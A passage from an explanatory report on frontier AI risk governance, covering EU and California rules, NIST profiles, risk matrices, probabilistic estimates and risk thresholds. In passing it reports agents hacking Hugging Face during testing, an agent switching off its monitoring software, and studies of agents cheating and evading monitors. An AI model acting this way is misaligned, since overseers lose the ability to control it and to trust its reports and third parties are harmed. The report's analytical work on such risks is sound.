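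These positions are compatible if each party's responsibility depends on what it can do. A developer can't set tax policy or decide how many officials a government employs. But it may be able to estimate how much work its customers hand over to its models without human review, and few others have the data to do so. That estimate is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure.

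## Fixed risk lists and thresholds in EU and California rules

A developer that follows the NIST framework chooses which harms to include when it maps risks. It can leave one out because the evidence is weak, or because thousands of other companies share the responsibility. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have removed some of that choice by naming certain catastrophic risks in advance. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess four kinds of risk and look for others, but they set their own risk limits. California's law defines a catastrophe with numerical thresholds, but it mainly requires disclosure.

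### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal term doesn't mean the same as systemic harm from many deployments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reprint the Act's definition, which has three parts:

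- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on its model and their customers.

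A chemical attack by one person can qualify if the attacker needed a frontier model's help. A résumé tool that rejects the same women at 100 employers might not qualify, because a fairly simple ranking model could cause the same harm.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold or consider ones based on capabilities.

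### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Suppose the company from the Berkeley example signs the Code and wants to sell its coding model in the EU.

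**Finding the risks.** The company has to assess four "specified" risks whatever its model is for:

- CBRN attacks or accidents, including help that significantly lowers the barriers for attackers
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company could truthfully enter "writing software" as its model's purpose under Map 1.1 and never consider chemistry, but the Code doesn't let it exclude CBRN risks because it sells a programming tool.

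The company must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types of harm, which match those in the Act's definition, and a long list of examples that includes discrimination, economic security, the environment and concentration of power. It also considers past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It then keeps the risks that fit the legal definition. One possible risk is that the model introduces the same mistake into thousands of products at once.

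**Writing scenarios.** For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about. The Code lets the company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided they are "appropriate". The six-step chain from a bad tendency to a serious incident, described for the research agents, would be a reasonable scenario for loss of control.

The company analyzes each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. Its testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the people likely to misuse it. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The Code allows estimates in words, such as "moderate", so outsiders still can't interpret a rating such as "low".

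To decide whether to proceed, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It may use other criteria only for risks that it identified itself and that don't suit tiers. It also leaves a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market.

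This is a much firmer stopping rule than NIST's passage on catastrophic risks, but the company still chooses the tiers. It could adapt its 15-point limit on uplift for inexperienced hackers, and a competitor could justify a limit of 40 points. Anthropic's weapons thresholds arguably fit the scheme, since its best models in 2026 have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A company can also revise its tiers, as Anthropic revised CB-2, if it records how and why.

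The main advance over the Berkeley profile is that a regulator sees the company's reasoning. Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

A company can skip some work, such as outside evaluation, if the new model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. The exemption allows minor gains in capability, which could in principle add up over several releases, a kind of gradual increase that Raman and colleagues warned about.

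### A sample framework built from the list

Signatories also write a framework that explains how they will carry out these steps. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a sample written for a hypothetical frontier developer, and real companies may copy it. METR drew mainly on the third draft of the EU Code and secondarily on a document about the common elements of companies' safety policies. METR doesn't name NIST's framework as a main source.

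In a later version, METR (2025) has the developer assess four risks taken from the Code (cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and then identify any others. A company selling a coding tool and one selling an AI companion would therefore start with the same four categories, even though emotional dependence is a much more obvious danger for the companion. NIST's profile has a category for that danger (human-AI configuration), but a developer using METR's sample would have to identify it in the search for further risks.

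Shared dependence on one model, job losses and the gradual loss of human influence have no main category either. The sample is a good guide to meeting the Code, but METR didn't intend it to show the ideal framework and hadn't reviewed it for legal compliance.

### Signatures and enforcement

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

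The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

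The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

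The hardest test so far concerns agents that hacked outside organizations, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during its developer's testing.

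The Code may cover this situation better than the Act does. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and to consider the risks of using a model, which would include using it for their own research. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it's unclear whether the Commission could punish a signatory for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

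The Commission also has few people to check this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A team of 36 could probably read the reports of 5 to 15 companies closely, but not those for hundreds of models.

### California's numbers

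California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A California State Assembly analysis adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model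 does one of several listed things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades its developer's control

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists exclusions for risks from publicly accessible information, for lawful federal government activity, and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

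The numbers make the size of a catastrophe much clearer than NIST's undefined "catastrophic risks". Raman and colleagues wanted governments to set the severity of harm that society will accept, and California has at least set a threshold. The threshold is partly arbitrary, and an earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The law has no threshold for likelihood. In the weapons example, a model raised an attacker's chance of killing 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. That death toll is 200 times the law's threshold, but lawyers could still disagree about whether an increase of 0.2 percentage points is "material".

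California's definition also requires the losses to come from a single incident, so it wouldn't cover the extortion with the coding model in the Berkeley example. That extortion cost $68 million a month. The losses would pass $1 billion in 15 months, but each criminal's campaign would cost only $3.4 million.

California's rules might not cover the $5 billion attack on a power grid either. The attack is large enough, but if a human attacker directed the model throughout, the model wouldn't have acted without meaningful human oversight. The EU's cyber offense category clearly includes help to human attackers, so the company would have to assess the attack under the EU rules.

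Large developers must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, they must describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. They must also update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025).

NIST's framework is an obvious candidate for a national standard, so the law gives developers a reason to discuss it publicly. But describing an approach is a weaker duty than adopting a standard. A company could arguably comply with one vague paragraph expressing regard for NIST, though readers could compare it with competitors' accounts.

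### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Meta, which hasn't signed the EU Code, among the signatories. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

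There is no clear sign yet that NIST will help put the accord into practice, although its Govern and Manage functions address many of the same issues. Auditors can confirm that a company has a risk committee, tests its models and reports to its board. But unless they also have a list of risks to ask about, two companies could pass the same audit after investigating quite different dangers.

The administration has written a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finalized the text in August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, companies outside the process can't follow the testing method, and the public can't judge whether it covers loss of control.

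### Comparing the rules with the US profiles

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | NIST's AI 600-1 | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Compulsory, with measurable tiers | Expert-level help, if one incident could pass the harm limits | On the list, with no step for estimating likelihood | A factor to check, with a limit the developer sets |
| Loss of control | Compulsory, with measurable tiers | Evading the developer's control, if one incident could pass the harm limits | No category | Several factors to check |
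| Harm from many deployments | Only if the developer's search finds it and it fits the legal definition | Only if one incident passes the limits and involves listed conduct | Homogenization is on the list | Simultaneous failures and labor disruption are factors |

All four documents list **weapons** as a danger, so the wording matters most. California's test is whether a model gives expert-level assistance, and a model might help many novices a little without ever doing so. The EU phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" is closer to what uplift trials measure. It might even cover a model whose confident but useless advice persuades more people to attempt an attack, since believing that an attack would be too hard is also a barrier.

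A fixed list makes the most difference for loss of control. The developer of the logistics agent that switched off its monitoring software could comply with AI 600-1 without testing for this behavior, and could cite that compliance in its defense in Texas. A signatory of the EU Code would have to assess loss of control before release. It could still run a poor test, but the AI Office would receive the results and could ask for more.

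The Code's tiers fit this risk imperfectly because signatories must define them by capabilities but can choose whether to add propensities. In the calculation for the research agents, the rate at which agents misused an opportunity was one of the most important terms. A developer could set a tier at "able to disable a standard monitor when told to" and leave out how often the model does so without instructions.

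Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* observes that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of loss of control, even though both the Code and SB 53 refer to it. California's $1 billion threshold happens to be close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate a deviation from a bounded loss of control. If an agent wiped one company's database, the damage would normally fall below both figures. The incident might still be good evidence of a larger risk, and California's definition covers risks that haven't yet led to harm.

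California's law also applies more clearly to agents that a developer uses internally, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes development and use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company with 400 research agents were large enough for the law to apply, it would have to report to California even if it never released the model.

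The profiles do best on **harms from many deployments**. If a faulty update to a shared model stopped all 1,000 organizations that use it, and each lost $10 million, the total loss would be $10 billion, ten times California's $1 billion threshold. But the loss would fall outside California's definition because the model wouldn't have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. The Berkeley profile's factor for simultaneous failures covers this loss directly, although using the profile is voluntary.

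Under the EU Code, the developer should at least consider such an outage, because the Code's examples for identifying risks include risks to critical sectors and economic security. The developer might then reject the risk because a weaker model could fail in the same way, so the danger isn't specific to advanced capabilities. One could reply that so many organizations chose this model because it was among the most capable. The definition supports either reading, and the chairs urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

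### Slow harms and the search for unlisted risks

Gradual harms are even easier to leave out. Under the EU scheme, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if, among other things, it develops quickly, is hard to reverse or can set off other risks. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would match the last two. Samwald and colleagues also mention concentration of power, so a conscientious developer could include this loss. But it might take decades, involve hundreds of models and never produce an incident to report.

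The harmful manipulation category covers only part of the damage to public information. It includes a campaign that uses a model to deceive voters, but probably not a general decline in trust caused by millions of people seeing uncoordinated fakes, because that decline involves no strategic attempt to change what people believe.

There are good reasons to keep a compulsory list short. Developers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, regulators can check the tests, and a company that skips them has obviously broken its promise. An entry on declining trust would be much harder to enforce. It could also take staff away from weapons testing, where a single missed capability might lead to thousands of deaths. A long list could encourage companies to write a paragraph about every risk and investigate none properly.

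The EU's open-ended search for other risks is meant to make up for the short list, but it depends on the company's willingness to look for them. Each additional risk requires scenarios, analysis and acceptance criteria, and might delay a release. A regulator can easily notice a missing cyber evaluation, but can't easily tell whether a company found no further risks because there were none or because it hardly looked.

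Signatories must describe how they searched for risks, so the AI Office could compare their reports to help spot superficial searches. If four developers of similar models listed simultaneous outages and a fifth didn't, the office could ask the fifth to explain. Comparing reports wouldn't reveal a harm that all five had overlooked, but the office can also tell companies about risks it has noticed, and they must take that information into account. SB 53's definition doesn't include unlisted risks, so California's legislature would have to amend the law to cover them.

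## Rating rare and severe harms across the cases

For weapons, loss of control and systemic harm alike, a developer that reaches Map 5.1 can describe a catastrophe in some detail but can only guess how likely it is. NIST accepts almost any rating method, and the choice matters because two methods can rank the same risks in opposite orders.

### How a risk matrix can rank two hazards wrongly

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team rates each risk on both scales, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the ratings to get a score. Matrices are popular because a team can fill one in during a meeting with very little data.

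Suppose hazard A has a 30% chance of happening each year and would cost 10 units, and hazard B has a 0.01% chance and would cost 1,000,000. (The numbers are invented, and a unit could be a death or $1,000.)

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 30% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it happens | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Matrix score | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss per year | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 |

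A team using the matrix would deal with A first, although B's expected loss is 33 times as large.

One reason is that each step on such a scale usually stands for a multiple, such as ten times the likelihood or ten times the harm. The ratings therefore behave like logarithms, so a team should add them rather than multiply them. Adding them here gives 6 for both hazards, which is still wrong because the scales stop at 1 and 5. B would get the same ratings if it caused 100 million units of harm or if its chance were one in a million.

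*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical analysis, found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that users would do better choosing at random. Frontier models fit that pattern fairly well, because wrong answers are common and mostly do little harm, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and catastrophic.

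Cox also warned that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, and that a ranking is a poor guide to spending. If preventing A costs 2 units a year and preventing B costs 200, only A is worth preventing given the expected losses above, even though B is the larger risk.

These objections are less serious for the hospital group with its résumé tool, because most of its risks are frequent and limited. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them, not abolishing them. For a frontier developer, though, a red-amber-green chart is probably the worst method NIST allows.

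### When the probability could be wrong by a factor of 100

B ranks first by expected loss only if the 0.01% estimate is roughly right. If the true figure could be 100 times lower or higher, B's chance is between 0.0001% and 1% a year, and its expected loss is between 1 and 10,000. At the low end of that range, B is a smaller risk than A.

The two are equal when B's chance is 0.0003%, or three in a million. A developer can't establish from experience that B is rarer than that, because the rule of three would require a million years without an incident.

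If every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, B has an 88% chance of being the larger risk. Its average expected loss is then about 1,100, or 11 times the figure for the middle estimate, because the high probabilities contribute nearly all of the total. A developer that records only "0.01%" has therefore understated the risk, even if that number is a fair midpoint.

But averaging ranks a hazard higher the less anyone knows about it, so a vague fear could displace a carefully studied danger. For example, a team that knew B's chance only to within a factor of 1,000 would calculate an average of about 7,200. It is better to record the whole range, the evidence for each end, and the point at which the decision would change.

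### Giving more weight to the worst case

Some lawyers and economists would stop trying to estimate the probability and focus on the worst outcome. Kolt (2024) applies this idea to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan is an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterward. Kolt argues that market forces are unlikely to deal with such events because AI companies don't bear the cost of harm spread across society, and that US and EU proposals mostly addressed immediate risks.

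Kolt's fifth principle for regulators is that cost-benefit analysis should "place greater weight on worst-case outcomes". Kolt draws on legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on the maximin rule, under which a regulator picks the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein considers this a poor rule for most policy, but useful where nobody can assign probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

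Strict maximin would have a regulator pay almost 1,000,000 units a year to prevent hazard B, whether its chance was 1% or one in a billion. Expected loss would justify paying 100 at the middle estimate, and between 1 and 10,000 across the range. Maximin is a bad fit for B because the hazard's probability, estimated at 0.0001% to 1%, is very uncertain but not completely unknown.

Weapons uplift is similar. Researchers have measured part of an attacker's chance of success, and that evidence is worth using. Strict loss of control, in which people never regain control, comes closer to Knightian uncertainty.

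Even there, maximin may not give a clear answer. Kolt rejects the precautionary principle of putting safety first no matter what, partly because holding a technology back has drawbacks too. The worst result could be a pandemic whether or not a model is released, since the model might help someone cause one or help doctors stop one.

Giving the worst case extra weight is a milder principle than maximin and easier to defend. Anthropic's 2025 decision to sell Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards is a reasonable example. The principle doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, so two regulators could both follow it and reach different decisions.

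Kolt also wants regulators to run experiments, and suggests planting flaws in high-risk systems to see whether people offered a reward can find them. The company with 400 research agents could do something similar by staging 200 forbidden actions and counting how many its monitor catches. This would replace one of the guesses in its calculation with a measurement, at least for the kinds of misbehavior it staged.

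### Bands in place of scores

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear plants. They trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work out the probability of each sequence. For a power network, they can combine the failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

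Their version keeps the chains of events but replaces precise probabilities with broad bands, such as one per order of magnitude. Hazard A would fall in the bands for a 10–100% chance and a loss of 10–100, so its expected loss would be 1 to 100. Hazard B would fall in the bands for a 0.01–0.1% chance and a loss of 1–10 million, so its expected loss would be 100 to 10,000. This ranks the two hazards correctly, and the team needs little more information than it did for the matrix.

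Assessors build the chains forward, by asking what harm might follow from something the model can do, and backward, by asking what would have to happen before a harm such as a long power failure. The backward search could reveal a route that a developer missed by thinking only about its model's most impressive abilities.

Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Harm from incompetence occurs when a system fails at something people want, and harm from competence occurs when it succeeds at something they don't want. Ordinary accuracy tests mainly find the first kind. The team expects the second kind to include the larger harms, and weapons uplift clearly belongs in that category.

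Another of their techniques is to imagine one ability at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. In the three-stage weapons example, a developer would imagine a model that plans perfectly. If that hardly raised the overall chance of success, the developer would know to test next how much the model helps with laboratory work, even without knowing the probability of an attack.

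Bands are less satisfactory for long chains. The estimate of one serious incident a century for the research agents came from multiplying five guessed rates. Suppose the company knows each rate only to within a tenfold band, with its guess in the middle. If the errors are independent, the true rate will usually fall between one incident in about 5 years and one in about 1,800. If all five guesses err in the same direction, it could be anywhere from three a year to one in 30,000 years. A report card that read "once a century" would leave out most of this uncertainty, although the method requires assessors to document their assumptions.

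### What happened when experts supplied the numbers

A developer that wants narrower ranges can ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies.

For each kind, they first estimated yearly losses with little or no use of AI, based on case studies, threat intelligence and a specialist's review. They used four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from either of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used a computer to draw many random combinations from the estimates and produce a range of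 possible losses.

The experts' estimates came from a modified Delphi study, in which people make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the questioning also follows a four-step protocol meant to reduce overconfidence. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers also had a language model play various experts for all nine scenarios, and one human specialist checked its answers.

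The best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, so a developer that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss some of the added risk.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. This may be partly an artifact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As with hazard B, much of an average can come from the top of the range, so cutting off the top lowers the average even if the middle estimate stays the same.

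The human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. After these differences passed through the whole model, the two groups' estimates of the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' average was also above the middle half of their results, because a few very high values raised it substantially.

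The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven of 20 invited experts answered every question, and some understood the questions differently. The experts thought the models of that time might raise a cybercrime group's chance of success with malware by 5–10%.

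Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the main benefit of the numbers is that critics can see which one they dispute, which they can't do with a rating like "low". The researchers also ask for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one, which avoids a weakness in the research-agent calculation. For the agents, the company would estimate how often the monitor fails against an agent that has already beaten the access controls. If it failed one time in two instead of one in ten, the estimate would rise from one incident a century to one every 20 years.

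This method is also easiest to apply to cybercrime, because attacks happen constantly and leave records. For biological weapons, the least certain terms are the number of attempts and the deaths per attack, and these experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind. A severe loss of control has no past rate to start from.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

After rating a risk, a developer needs to know what rating is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger. A capability threshold is something a model can do, as in Anthropic's weapons thresholds and the EU Code's tiers. A risk threshold directly sets the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm.

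Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

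For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that different regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

A rough estimate can be good enough if it is far from the limit. In one of the invented weapons examples, the model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.2% to 1.2%. That increase is 10,000 times the most lenient limit in the survey, which was for a tenth as many deaths. The developer's estimate could be 1,000 times too high and the model would still exceed the limit. AI may bring much greater benefits than a chemical store or a railway tunnel, which could justify a higher limit, but the limit would have to be far higher for this model to pass.

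According to Koessler and colleagues, risk thresholds stated in deaths or dollars let a company hold cyberattacks and weapons to the same standard. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no one assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

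Because risk estimates are so unreliable, "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that society or the company set a risk threshold, use it to help choose a capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions.

Suppose the limit is 10 extra expected deaths a year. With two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, the model can raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%, so the capability threshold is a 1.5-fold improvement. The central estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial, about 1.4, is below this threshold, but the top of its interval, 2.62, is above it.

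That threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. The permitted improvement would be only 1.2-fold with five attempts a year, and sixfold with one attempt every five years. A company that announces a capability threshold has implicitly assumed some number of attempts, even if it never wrote the number down. This is the best argument for doing the risk calculation anyway and publishing it next to the threshold, so that outsiders can at least dispute the assumption.

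Murray and colleagues add that a company that measures only capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. This is fair, but their own results support Koessler and colleagues on the practical question, because an estimate that changes by a factor of ten with the choice of estimators shouldn't decide a close case by itself.

A regulator would also have to define which risks count toward the limit and over what period. US space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Without a combined limit, an AI developer could divide a large risk into enough small scenarios that each one passed. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle but could leave out a biological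 weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

A capability threshold is useful only if testing a model reveals something about its safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* disputes that it does, arguing that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context. NIST's Map function starts from much the same idea.

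Their clearest example is phishing. A fraudulent email may contain only a deadline and a request to click a link. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never processes. To stop a model from writing such emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too. Likewise, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to ensure it never helped a bioterrorist.

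Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters. They want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it can't fix will have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

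The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. According to the essay, the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many other failures, such as accidents and reward hacking. The exceptions include synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

Their position has developed since then. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They favor many kinds of defense, of which alignment is only one, and want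 society's resilience to become central.

Kapoor and colleagues are also testing capabilities themselves. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they plan regular tests of whether agents can do long, open-ended projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models, which is sensible because later agents may succeed where these failed.

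### Deciding before there is a context

The case for starting with capability rests on timing. A developer has to decide whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to publish the weights. Nobody is using the model yet at the first decision, and the developer can't take back published weights, however harmful their later uses turn out to be. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals fail to face the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. Waiting for a finished product and a list of customers before rating the risk makes that mistake if the danger can begin during development.

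*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to the essay by arguing that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. Cullen considers blanket statements that exclude either unhelpful, because the skill lies in choosing the right place for each measure.

Early warning of attackers' abilities requires capability testing, so both sides would test a new model before release. They differ more over what should happen if the results are bad. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen defenses elsewhere, but the developer doesn't control those. If DNA suppliers needed two years to improve their screening of orders, a warning six months before release would help only if the developer delayed the release, which it does control.

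The evidence on **weapons** partly supports each argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information was readily available and that practical steps, such as obtaining materials and growing cells, were the hard part. The Active Site trial supports this only in part, since poor advice from the models also held novices back. Newer models avoid several of those mistakes, so a new model can increase the danger even if the people, laboratories and suppliers stay the same.

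Context is more useful for deciding what to do next. Anthropic offers separate public and restricted versions of its best model, which is roughly what someone who favors assessing risk by context would recommend. But the company needed capability tests to know that biology was worth restricting. For weapons, then, a developer should start with capability and use context to estimate the number of attackers, the obstacles they face and the likely damage.

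For **loss of control**, experimenters have varied the model and the context separately. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates differed enormously between models given the same scenarios, so much of the difference must come from the models. In Dreadnode's study, stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating by the same models. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing both the model and its context.

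The timing argument is strongest here. A map that began with customers would have left out the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. The context for those agents was the developer's own computers. A developer can and should map that context before release, because it is the model's first deployer.

Neither starting point works well for **systemic harm**. A mediocre model that 1,000 organizations depend on can cause a larger outage than a highly capable one with ten customers, and neither a capability test nor the context of a single bank would show the difference. Capability matters somewhat, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, but the number of dependent organizations matters far more.

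Risk thresholds could also leave out most of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only direct effects, which would exclude, for example, the displacement of workers by AI. The restriction is practical, because otherwise a developer would have to estimate every distant consequence of its model.

Kapoor and colleagues' proposal to make resilience central is more promising for these harms, because a hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer whichever model fails. A regulator could require such a fallback without settling whether the chance of a shared failure is one in 100 or one in 10,000, though it would still need a rough estimate to decide how much hospitals should spend on it.
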